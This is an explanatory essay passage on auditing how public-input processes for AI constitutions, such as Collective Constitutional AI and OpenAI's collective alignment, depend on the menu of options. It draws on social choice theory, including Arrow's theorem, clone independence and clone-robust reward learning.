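# Testing Whether Collective Results Survive a Different Set of Options

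## How a public input process turns statements into rules for an AI system

A public input process for an AI system lets members of the public propose rules for the system's behaviour and vote on them. The developer then trains a model on the rules that do well, or uses them to revise its own rules. Participants can vote only on a limited set of options, called the menu. Somebody has to write the first statements, remove unsuitable ones, decide which statements express the same idea, and choose how to group participants when counting votes.

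A sensitivity audit is a planned test of how much the collective result changes when an auditor alters the menu of options, or how it is processed, in ways a reasonable organiser could defend. The aim is to find out whether the same people would have produced different rules if the organisers had written, removed or grouped the options differently.

This section follows one process from start to finish to show where such differences could enter. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that experiments with public input into AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to pick rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) give the full account in *Collective Constitutional AI*. To their knowledge, the result was the first language model a developer had fine-tuned on public input.

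The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. For each prompt in a training set, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for the company's model, Claude. CIP found the technique promising because written principles let the public understand the rules a model follows and have a say in them.

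### Collecting statements and votes

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. Two screening questions limited the sample to people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Pilots without this filter drew confused and off-topic submissions.

Participants voted on Polis, an open-source web platform that shows one short statement at a time and lets them agree, disagree or pass. They could also write their own statements, which Polis then showed to others, so the set of statements grew during the vote. Participants could see different statements from one another. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the order as semi-random, with the software more likely to show statements that are new, that tend to win agreement, or that help to show where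 a participant stands relative to the others. The team made one change to the platform for this experiment, which was to require participants to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30, before writing their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense.

Organisers add seed statements before voting starts so that the first participants have something to vote on. Here they added 21. Seven were inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and the team wrote the rest to cover a range of views, including two that contradict each other (one puts the common good above individual preferences, the other puts individual liberty above collective welfare). The seeds also showed participants what form a statement should take. In pilots without them, people often misunderstood the task and proposed rules outside its scope.

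Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but their totals give about 38 per participant. Dividing the votes by the number of submitted statements gives 34. On either figure, the average participant voted on a small share of the available statements.

Moderation means accepting, rejecting or rewording submitted statements. According to Anthropic's announcement of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), CIP did this alone, using criteria agreed in advance with Anthropic. The moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or badly phrased, and those that asked for something technically impossible or for a product feature. When possible, they reworded a statement instead of removing it, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually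 harass users." After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of those submitted.

Some of these removals discarded substantive views. CIP rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and changing its constitution could not give it one. That technical reason is sound, but the statement also expresses a view about how an AI system should treat its users' wrongdoing, and the final rules do not reflect how much support that view had.

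### Opinion groups and the consensus score

Polis arranges the votes in a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, entering +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most cells are empty because nobody votes on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops participants who cast fewer than seven votes. Then it applies principal components analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which the rows differ most, and keeps the top two. It uses these two directions to place each participant as a point on a flat map, close to people who voted similarly.

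A second standard method, k-means clustering, divides the map into opinion groups. It assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries values of k from two to five and keeps the one that best separates the groups. For Collective Constitutional AI, it found two groups, which had 708 and 386 members before the team removed invalid participants. The number of groups is less certain than it looks on the map, since Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, could not always use the final votes to reproduce the number Polis had reported.

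The groups matter because they enter the score that decides which statements win. Group-aware consensus, or GAC, is the product, over all opinion groups, of the estimated chance that a member of the group agrees with the statement. For a statement s and a set of groups G:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over every group g in G

Polis estimates each probability as (1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of all votes) within the group. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted and keep a few early votes from producing an extreme value. Passes count in the denominator, so they lower the estimate.

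Suppose that 89 of 98 voters in Group A and 39 of 48 in Group B agree with a statement. The estimates are 90/100 = 0.90 and 40/50 = 0.80, so the GAC is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Suppose that 96 of the 98 voters in Group A agree with a second statement, but only 24 of the 48 in Group B do. Its GAC is 0.97 × 0.50 = 0.485, even though 82 per cent of all voters agree with it, not far below the 88 per cent for the first.

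That gap is intentional. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the makers of Polis, says the multiplication guards against the tyranny of the majority, because even a small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring well. It also warns that scores "can vary significantly" depending on the groups chosen.

### From scores to principles

The statements' GAC scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The scores alone did not determine a cut-off, so the team counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, found 95, and went down the public ranking until it had collected 95 distinct ideas there too. Two people independently split the statements into ideas and resolved their differences by discussion. The resulting cut-off was a GAC of 0.723, which a statement reaches when the estimated chance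 of agreement is slightly above 85 per cent in both groups.

Huang and colleagues chose 95 for practical reasons. They had not modified the training algorithms and expected them to work best on a constitution similar in length and density to the developer's. Matching the length also made the two constitutions easier to compare. But it meant that the developer's constitution determined the size of the public's, and the cutoff fell only a little above the median score. The invented statement with a GAC of 0.72 would have missed it. If one more member of Group B had agreed instead of disagreeing, the statement's score would have been 0.90 × 0.82 = 0.738, and it would have become a rule.

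Next, three people independently merged statements with much the same meaning, again settling differences by consensus. For example, they combined bans on making racist or sexist remarks, on encouraging racism, and on discriminating by race or sexual preference into one statement. Constitutional AI needs instructions to a grader, so the team then reworded the statements, turning "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished text, Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles. Anthropic trained one model on these principles and another on the company's own 58 to compare the two.

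### Decision points

A decision point is a step where an organiser could defend more than one choice. The team was unusually open about these. Anthropic's post describes the "subjective judgment calls" one by one, and Huang and colleagues add several more. The team also named alternatives for most of them.

| Decision point | Choice in 2023 | Alternatives the team named |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Representative US sample, already familiar with generative AI | Social media adverts, the team's own networks, referrals starting from AI affinity groups |
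| Platform | Polis | Remesh; All Our Ideas, for which the team built a prototype and dropped it at the last minute |
| Seed statements | 21 examples | A different set of examples |
| Statements to keep | Highest GAC, up to 95 ideas | Another threshold; a target based on the number of principles; all statements, weighted by GAC |
| Duplicates | Merging | Leaving them in |
| Wording | Rewriting by hand | A fixed template around the unaltered statement |

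For moderation the team set out no rival rule, and conceded that reasonable people could disagree with its decisions.

These alternatives could have changed the results. All Our Ideas shows people two statements and asks which they prefer, so it can rank rules by priority even when nearly everyone accepts them, which agree-or-disagree voting does poorly. Leaving duplicates in would have given more weight to ideas that many people submitted separately. Anthropic acknowledged that this might have better preserved majority opinion and said it was unsure whether it had made the right trade-off.

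Huang and colleagues note that selecting statements by a GAC threshold, merging them and mapping them into principles all introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning that analysts can influence a finding through choices that are each legitimate. To limit this, they used a numerical score where possible, had several people work independently, and changed wording as little as they could. Agreement among three colleagues guards against one person's mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that another team given the same 275 statements would have merged the same ones. The paper lists "sensitivity analyses on methodological choices" among its future work.

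The team thought the seed statements were unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants contributed so many others and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. That may be right, but it is untested, and the published material gives some reason for doubt. The earliest participants had to vote on every available statement before they could write one, so they saw the seeds as examples before making the first additions. Nine of the 21 seeds also appear in the 75 principles, some almost word for word and some merged with participants' statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution, including the rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Participants might have written equivalent rules unprompted, especially obvious ones such as asking that a chatbot be helpful. A run with different seeds could test whether they would.

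### Public input in 2026

For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained small models, the size of its Claude Instant, to save time and computing cost, and the training details now have little bearing on current systems. The way of asking the public has also changed. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged a chatbot's answers instead of voting on rules. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four candidate responses to each and explained the ranking. Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for places where participants disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on intended model behaviour, and drafted amendments. The company adopted some, deferred others and set others aside.

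The options in this process are prompts and responses, and OpenAI supplied both. It acknowledged that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, and that it had not asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It did run a small sensitivity check, using two automated methods to draw proposals from the rankings. One method read large batches of conversations and the other read one conversation at a time, and OpenAI found "substantial overlap" between the proposals. It gave no figure for the overlap and said that results could change with the model used for interpretation.

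As of March 2026, public feedback is one of several inputs to OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an internal process in which any employee can propose changes and a cross-functional group approves the final text. OpenAI therefore makes some decisions after public input ends, when reviewers weigh the public's preferences against safety policy and product plans. An outsider cannot recompute these decisions from a table of votes.

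### What an audit varies and what it leaves alone

A sensitivity audit changes how the options are handled while keeping the people and their views the same, whereas a check of the sample changes the people. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and came from one country, and that they depended on PureSpectrum's demographic data, which did not let them balance the sample by race. The screening questions also excluded anyone with no interest in generative AI. A larger and better balanced sample would ease these problems, but even ten thousand people voting on the same 275 statements would have had no say on the ones that CIP removed.

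Checks on the trained model measure whether it follows its rules, which the audit does not test. Huang and colleagues had only indirect evidence on this question. A model could follow all 75 principles even if an equally defensible set of options would have led to a different list, and it could break a principle that every version of the process would have produced.

How an auditor can test a choice depends on whether it took effect before or after people voted. The team released its anonymised votes and analysis code, so anyone can regroup the participants, move the cut-off or undo a merger, and then recompute the list. But if the seed statements steered people away from a subject, the data contain no votes on the statements they might have written about it. An auditor then has to estimate those votes or ask people to vote on a new set of statements.

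## When a result should change with the menu and when it should not

A process is not necessarily flawed if an audit finds that a different menu would have produced different rules. If people accepted a rule because nobody had thought of a better one, they should get the better one once somebody offers it. But they have reason to complain if a rule won only because the organisers also listed a third rule that nobody wanted. To tell such cases apart, an auditor can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

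### Changing the votes and changing the menu

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking. One condition he set was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard form. Take a fixed menu, two options x and y on it, and two profiles R and R*, where a profile is a list of everybody's rankings. Write R|{x, y} for the part of a profile that concerns only x and y, and f(R) for the collective ranking that the procedure derives from R. IIA is then the requirement that:

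if R|{x, y} = R*|{x, y}, then f(R)|{x, y} = f(R*)|{x, y}

If nobody changes how they rank x against y, the collective ranking of x and y must stay the same, even if people change how they rank the other options.

This definition holds the menu fixed and lets only opinions change. A separate condition, contraction consistency, covers changes to the menu. It requires an option that wins from a menu to also win from any smaller menu that still contains it.

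The Borda count, a common way of scoring rankings, shows how the two conditions differ. With three options, an option gets two points from each voter who ranks it first, one from each who ranks it second and none from those who rank it last. Suppose three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A.

| Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with A > B > C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
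| Two with B > C > A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. If the organisers remove C and recount, each voter gives one point to the remaining option they prefer, and A beats B 3 to 2. No voter has changed their ranking, and C was never a serious contender, since all five voters prefer B to it.

This reversal breaks contraction consistency, because B wins from the larger menu and loses from the smaller one. It does not break IIA, which concerns a fixed menu. If all three options stay on the menu but the last two voters move C to the bottom, so that they rank B over A over C, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. All five voters still order A and B as before, but the collective order of the two has flipped, so the Borda count breaks IIA.

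Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, trace the confusion between the two conditions back to Arrow, who illustrated his condition with an example that changes the menu. In his example, one candidate is deleted from an election and a recount turns a win into a tie. They also show that keeping the old scores does not avoid the difficulty. If an organiser strikes C from the list without recounting, B stays ahead of A, which satisfies contraction consistency. But B then beats A only because of what voters thought of C, which is no longer an option. An auditor who removes a statement should therefore report whether the scores come from a recount.

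Under the Borda count, an organiser who is free to list either C or D as the third option can decide whether B or A wins. When C is listed, two of the five voters put A last and nobody puts B last, and a defender of the Borda count could say this is useful information. But it depends on which third option the organiser picks. If D replaces C, and the first three voters rank D between A and B while the other two rank it last, A beats B by 8 points to 4.

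The same arithmetic can affect how a model is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score responses from those comparisons. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) present a theorem about an idealised version with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores. In that version, the standard training objective ranks responses exactly by Borda score, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to another drawn from the candidates. If A, B and C were equally likely responses and the five voters were the annotators, the reward model would score B above A, but without C it would score A above B. Real training departs from these conditions. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often reduce the comparisons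 of each pair to a majority verdict first, which amounts to ranking responses by how many others they beat. Under that rule, A wins in this example with or without C.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

An auditor might demand that changing the menu never reverse the order of two options. The collective order of x and y would then have to be the same on every menu as on the menu containing only x and y. On that menu, people can express opinions only about x against y. The collective order of x and y would therefore depend only on those opinions, and the procedure would satisfy IIA.

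Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no procedure can satisfy IIA together with four other conditions: it accepts any combination of individual rankings; it produces a ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles; it places x above y whenever everybody does; and it has no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always prevail. Complete menu independence therefore requires giving up one of these four. Majority voting on each pair of options, for example, satisfies IIA but can put A above B, B above C and C above A. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes later research as showing that a rule that works from rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and individual vetoes only if it lets opinions about other options influence the order of A and B.

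An audit that failed every menu-dependent ranking rule would therefore fail nearly all the rules anyone would want to use. But Arrow's theorem concerns what can happen under some possible set of rankings, and real opinions may be more orderly. Suppose the menu consists of versions of one rule, from very cautious to very permissive, and each person likes a version less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, majority voting on pairs always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Deleting other versions does not change the winner. An auditor who has the votes can check how closely they fit this pattern.

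Scholars also disagree about whether breaking IIA is a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mackie objected in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that the meaning of "irrelevant" shifts without notice. In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were plainly irrelevant to whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. IIA also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, which were relevant in the ordinary sense because he was on the ballot. Mackie's *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (2009) adds that almost all participants in experiments on social choice reject the condition.

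The political scientist Iain McLean defends IIA because rules that violate it are open to gross manipulation. The Borda example supports him, since the three supporters of A can elect A by falsely ranking B last, which gives A 6 points, C 5 and B 4. A violation of IIA is best treated as a warning that an irrelevant option or a dishonest ranking could change the result, not as proof that one has.

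### Sen's case for letting the menu matter

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) argued against the idea that good choices must be consistent across menus. He held that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will take the small slice when offered a small and a medium one. If the host adds a large slice, the guest will take the medium one. These choices break contraction consistency, but they make sense to anyone who knows the guest's rule of politeness.

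Menus can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would rather leave if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option reveals something about the acquaintance, so it would be odd to call the change of mind irrational.

When the argument is applied to public input, it needs three premises. One is that the process should find the rules people would support when they understand what is at stake. Someone who thinks it should record the opinions people already hold will reject this premise and see any learning during the vote as contamination. So organisers need to state the purpose of the process before an audit begins.

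Participants can learn something true and relevant from a new option. Suppose people are voting on whether a chatbot should remember everything a user tells it, and someone adds the statement "Users should be able to delete what the AI remembers about them." Some participants may then realise that stored conversations last, and turn against unlimited memory. A new option can also sway people without giving them any reason, as in decoy effects, where an inferior option makes a similar one look better. An auditor could distinguish the two cases by explaining the same fact to a fresh sample without adding the option. If the votes move in the same way, the information probably caused the original shift.

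The last premise is that informed opinions are a better basis for a rule than uninformed ones. This is easy to accept when the information is balanced, but harder when the organisers have supplied only considerations that favour one side. If all three premises hold, the result should change when a new option draws attention to something people had neglected. Strictly speaking, this change is not menu dependence, which requires people's views to stay the same, but the two look alike to an auditor who sees only the final lists.

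Some philosophers argue that the guest in the cake example never chose inconsistently between the same options, because taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is a different act from taking it when a larger one remains. This reply is useful to an auditor because a statement's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. "The AI should always be honest" sounds like a ban on deceiving users when it appears alone. When it appears next to "The AI may tell harmless white lies to be kind", agreeing with it also means rejecting white lies, and some people may reasonably stop agreeing.

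Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that people may care about the process of choosing, including who chooses, and that they may have to choose before they have made up their minds. The second point is a reason for caution about the first votes in the 2023 experiment, since participants who had never thought about a subject were probably easier to sway. They were allowed to pass, but that helped only if they did so.

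A result can also legitimately change when nobody learns anything. If someone adds an option E to the Borda example and all five voters rank it first, E should win. Contraction consistency permits this because it requires only that a winner still win when other options are removed, and E was not on the smaller menu.

### Changes that reveal a defect

Vote splitting is the most familiar defect. Suppose 100 people each pick one rule, and 60 want a chatbot to decline to diagnose illnesses while 40 want it to diagnose them. With one statement on each side, declining wins by 60 to 40. If the organisers list two versions of the statement about declining, its supporters might divide 35 to 25, and diagnosing would win with 40 votes even though 60 people still want the chatbot to decline. Clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to each other, are the clearest source of such splits.

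A cycle gives the same power to whoever sets the agenda. Conitzer and colleagues use an example with 23 voters to show that three well-known rules can elect three different winners. Four voters rank A over B over C, four rank A over C over B, nine rank B over C over A, four rank C over A over B, and two rank C over B over A. These rankings also contain a cycle, in which A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8.

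An organiser who leaves one option off the menu therefore picks the winner: A wins if C is missing, B if A is missing, and C if B is missing. Keeping all three does not solve this if people vote in rounds, because the option that enters last always wins. For example, if A faces B first, A wins that round and then loses to C. Each vote is an honest majority decision, but the voters' opinions give no reason to prefer one order to another.

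A missing option that has wide support is harder to find, because recounting the existing votes cannot reveal it. Some omissions are reasonable, such as leaving candidates who have died off a ballot or excluding a rule that no system could follow. An omission is a defect when the rule is feasible, many people would have supported it, and the organisers could not justify its omission to those people.

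### Riker's scepticism and Mackie's reply

The American political scientist William Riker drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same theory in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) reconstructs his reasoning. Different voting rules can give different results from the same preferences, and Arrow's theorem leaves no uniquely correct rule. The result therefore depends as much on the rule as on the voters. Riker called such results arbitrary. He meant that they need not reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they were random.

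Riker argued that a community cannot simply agree on one good rule and accept what it produces, because people can manipulate any such rule by controlling the agenda or voting insincerely, and an observer cannot tell from the result whether they did. He wrote that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (reproduced on the economics site Econlib). He also wrote that the idea that voting reveals the will of the people fails "merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

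Riker still thought elections were worth having because they let people remove bad rulers, whether or not the result expresses a common will. People who give public input into an AI system cannot vote the developer out, so the exercise has little value unless its result is evidence of what they think.

Mackie replies that the argument about manipulation is logically flawed. Manipulation might go undetected in any single vote, but it does not follow that it could go undetected in all votes taken together. Dowding compares this to reasoning that because you are unsure what your wife just said, you can never be sure what she has said. However, he thinks Riker's main claim does not depend on this faulty inference.

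The rest of Mackie's case is empirical. He cites research that found that cycles are absent or trivial in large electorates, and that the common voting rules agree closely on real preferences even though they diverge in invented examples. Earlier estimates that cycles are frequent assumed that every possible ranking was equally common. With even slight departures from that assumption, cycles become rarer as the number of voters grows. Mackie also argues that equal access to the agenda would reduce any remaining power over it.

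His reply refutes the claim that every result is meaningless, and makes the fragility of a particular result an empirical question. It is less reassuring about public input than about elections, because his evidence comes largely from political preferences, whereas a developer may put hundreds of statements to a vote and let its staff or partners decide which ones stay in. This moderation limits equal access to the agenda. Outsiders can use published votes to detect some kinds of interference, but not to find statements that were left out.

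One part of Riker's argument still holds. Dowding points out that nobody can measure the correct result without using some voting rule, so there is no independent answer to check the rules against. An auditor has the same problem with menus. If two equally defensible menus produce different lists of principles, the auditor can identify the principles that appear on both but cannot show that either list is the true one.

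### Why agree-or-disagree voting does not escape

Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, but Polis collects a separate verdict on each statement, which is a simple form of grading. Grading can avoid the theorem's impossibility result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd.

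This escape from Arrow's result depends on people using the grades in roughly the same way. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if people's thresholds for awarding a grade can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. The menu might also change a person's threshold, as when someone agrees with a mediocre statement after reading several bad ones. But even if the menu doesn't affect how anyone votes on a statement, the rest of the process can make the result depend on the menu.

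Polis forms opinion groups from the votes, so adding a statement on a divisive subject can redraw the groups and change the results for other statements. Suppose all 100 participants vote on a statement and 88 support it. The software first finds two groups of 50, with 44 supporters in each, which gives the statement a group-aware consensus score of 45/52 × 45/52, or about 0.75. Then a statement about religion is added, and the groups change to 60 and 40 people, with 59 and 29 supporters. The score falls to 60/62 × 30/42, or about 0.69. Under the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, the original statement is a rule before the addition but not afterwards, even though the same 88 people support it.

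The limit on places, set at 95 distinct ideas in 2023, is another way the menu can change the result. If the moderators had accepted three more statements, each with a new idea and a very high score, the three lowest ideas on the list would have dropped out without losing any votes. Repeating a popular idea would not have had this effect, because the team counted ideas, not statements. Using a fixed score as the threshold would prevent this, but would make the length of the list unpredictable.

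An organiser could close both routes by accepting every statement that wins, say, 80 per cent agreement among all voters. As long as the votes themselves did not shift, whether one statement was accepted would not depend on the others. But minorities would lose the protection that group scores give them, and many people would think independence from the menu does not justify that loss.

### A test for sorting changes

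The arguments so far suggest a test that an auditor can apply to each change between two menus, though it is not an established method.

1. **Is the change larger than chance would produce?** If repeating the process with the same menu gives differences of the same size, there is nothing to sort.
2. **Did people vote differently on statements that are on both menus?** If they did, the auditor should find out why. The change is legitimate if true and relevant information caused it, and defective if it came from a misleading impression or a decoy.
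3. **If the votes stayed the same, did a new option simply earn a place?** That is legitimate, including when it displaces another statement, as long as the organisers have a good reason for limiting the number of places.
4. **Did a statement on both menus rise or fall although nobody's vote on it changed?** Apart from ordinary displacement by a new option, this is defective unless the new option revealed something about the participants that the organisers' stated aims make relevant, and other reasonable options would have revealed it too.

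If a statement was missing from the original menu, the auditor should also ask how much support it would have had and whether the organisers can defend leaving it out. If the evidence needed to answer does not exist, the verdict is undecided, and the auditor should say what evidence would settle it.

The original Borda example fails at the fourth question. Adding C moves B ahead of A, but A stays ahead if D, an equally reasonable option, is added instead. Vote splitting fails there too, since a second version of a statement adds no information about what people want.

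The statement that fell from 0.75 to 0.69 is a harder case. Nobody's vote on it changed, so the fourth question applies. The organisers chose group scores to protect minorities, and the new statement about religion split off a group of 40 people whose support is weaker, which favours accepting the change. But 29 of those 40 support the statement, so the group is not united against it. The case is undecided because only one extra statement has been tested. The auditor should replace that extra statement with others on religion and see whether roughly the same 40 people still form a group. If they do, the division is real and the lower score is legitimate. If the group appears only with that one wording, the fall is a defect.

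The other case starts from a statement that the moderators rejected in 2023, "The AI should report illegal activity." Suppose an auditor puts it to a new sample, where it scores well, and support for a statement on keeping users' conversations private drops. The rejected statement then belongs in the result because it has support of its own. The moderators were justified in keeping it out of the training text because the model could not report anything, but they could still have collected votes on it and set it aside later.

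The drop in support for privacy is harder to judge. Participants may have realised that confidentiality can protect criminals, which is true and relevant, or they may have assumed that the chatbot could alert the police, which that model could not do. The auditor could tell another sample that confidentiality can protect criminals and that the model cannot report anyone. If support for privacy drops again, the change is legitimate. If it holds steady, the earlier drop probably rested on the false assumption and is a defect. Until someone runs that comparison, the auditor should leave the case undecided.

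## Duplicate and near-duplicate options

Some voting rules prevent vote splitting between options that voters treat as exact duplicates. Written statements are rarely exact duplicates, so an auditor also needs to know what happens when two options are similar but not identical.

### Independence of clones

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition called independence of clones. Clones are options that every voter ranks together. Under this condition, removing one clone while keeping another must not change whether any outside option wins, or whether some member of the clone set wins.

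Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant. A Chinese restaurant leads an Indian one by 52 per cent to 48. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters divide evenly between them. Under plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, each floor gets 26 per cent and the Indian restaurant wins with 48.

Instant runoff avoids this. It eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, passes those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeats. When one floor drops out, its votes go to the other, which wins by 52 to 48.

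Under the Borda count, clones can help the side that has them. Suppose 100 voters are choosing between a Chinese restaurant and an Indian restaurant whose two floors are listed as separate options, and everybody slightly prefers the same floor. The Chinese restaurant gets two points from each of its 52 supporters, for a total of 104. The preferred Indian floor gets one point from each of those 52 voters and two from each of the other 48, for a total of 148, and wins.

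Independence of clones is much weaker than IIA or contraction consistency, because it applies only when clones are added or removed. In the earlier example with 23 voters, instant runoff eliminates C first and elects A, but C wins if the organisers remove B. This violates contraction consistency but not independence of clones, because four voters rank A between B and C, so B and C are not clones. Several usable rules satisfy independence of clones.

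Independence of clones leaves open which clone should win. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) examines a stricter condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose the best set of clones and then the best option within that set. In one of the paper's examples, instant runoff elects an option even though nine of the 12 voters prefer its clone, which has only two first-place votes and is eliminated early. If the clones were two wordings of one principle, the developer would train the model on the wording that fewer voters preferred. Berker and colleagues found that most of the well-known clone-independent rules they examined fail composition consistency.

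### When options are only similar

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two options are by the share of voters who rank something between them and, separately, by the average number of options that voters rank between them. In the 23-voter example, B and C score 4/23, or about 0.17, on both measures.

He proves that if a rule follows the majority when only two options remain, it cannot extend the full guarantee to near-clones, however close they are. Suppose 50 voters rank X over Y over Z, 50 rank Z over Y over X, and one ranks X over Z over Y. Y and Z are exact clones, and X and Y are near-clones because only one of the 101 voters ranks another option between them. Every possible winner breaks the guarantee. If X wins, Y should win once X is removed, but Z beats Y by 51 to 50. If Y or Z wins, the other should win once the winner is removed, but X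 beats each of them by 51 to 50.

A weaker requirement is that organisers can remove at least one of the two near-clones without changing the result. Instant runoff, Schulze's rule and Ranked Pairs, three leading clone-independent rules, can fail even this requirement when there are four or more options. Ranked Pairs accepts majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

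Delemazure also tested how often this matters. One dataset came from the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to draft statements a group might agree on. It contained 2,581 sets of rankings, each made by five people ranking four statements. Exact clones appeared in 36.5 per cent of the sets, about twice the rate in random rankings. Another dataset covered 1,070 local elections in Scotland. The table gives the share of pairs that met the full independence condition, counting two options as near-clones if at most a fifth of voters separated them.

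| Rule | Exact clones, Habermas Machine | Near-clones, Habermas Machine | Near-clones, Scottish elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Borda count | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

The paper's caption labels these figures as violations, but its discussion treats them as successes, and only that reading fits the proven results for exact clones. With five voters, one person can easily change the winner, so the Scottish figures are a better guide to large votes. In both datasets, the clone-independent rules also performed better with near-clones. Their guarantee no longer holds if even one voter dissents, but much of the practical benefit remains.

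### Near-duplicates in reward learning

Near-duplicates are common when a language model writes the options. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each worded in many ways. The way the developer samples and filters responses partly determines how many wordings of each answer reach the annotators.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) ask whether near-duplicate responses affect the reward model used in training. They call a learning method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ and gives the two similar responses rewards within δ of each other. They prove that the standard method fails this test.

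It fails because it ranks responses by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate against all the other options. Suppose a user describes a symptom and annotators compare three replies. One names a likely cause, one recommends a doctor and one refuses to answer. Annotators prefer the cause to the doctor 60 per cent of the time, the doctor to the refusal 65 per cent of the time, and are evenly split between the cause and the refusal. Naming the cause ranks first, with an average win rate of 55 per cent against 52.5 for recommending a doctor. If the developer adds a paraphrase of the refusal and annotators' preferences stay the same, the average falls to 53.3 per cent for naming the cause and rises to 56.7 for recommending a doctor, which moves into first place.

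The proposed repair gives each response a weight and ranks responses by a weighted average:

weighted win rate of x = ∑ w(y) × P(x preferred to y), summed over every response y

The weight w(y) is the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to y than to any other response on the menu. Near-duplicates therefore split roughly one response's weight between them. In the example, if the three original replies had equal weights and the two refusals split one of those weights, naming the cause would rank first again.

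In the paper's illustration, responses are points on a square. Three points at corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth point close to the third changes the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and fourth points together have 0.42. The weights shift a little, but far less than if all four points counted equally. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust, provided people's preferences change only gradually with distance.

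They also ran a small experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, art came first. Under the weighted method, the averages stayed roughly the same. The case was constructed, and the researchers do not claim to know how often real data would produce such a reversal.

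Halpern and colleagues point out that the repair also depends on how the developer represents text as numbers, measures distance and defines the space of possible responses. If the distance measure places "The AI should report crimes" next to "The AI should not report crimes", the method will treat opposite rules as near-duplicates.

### Does repetition carry meaning?

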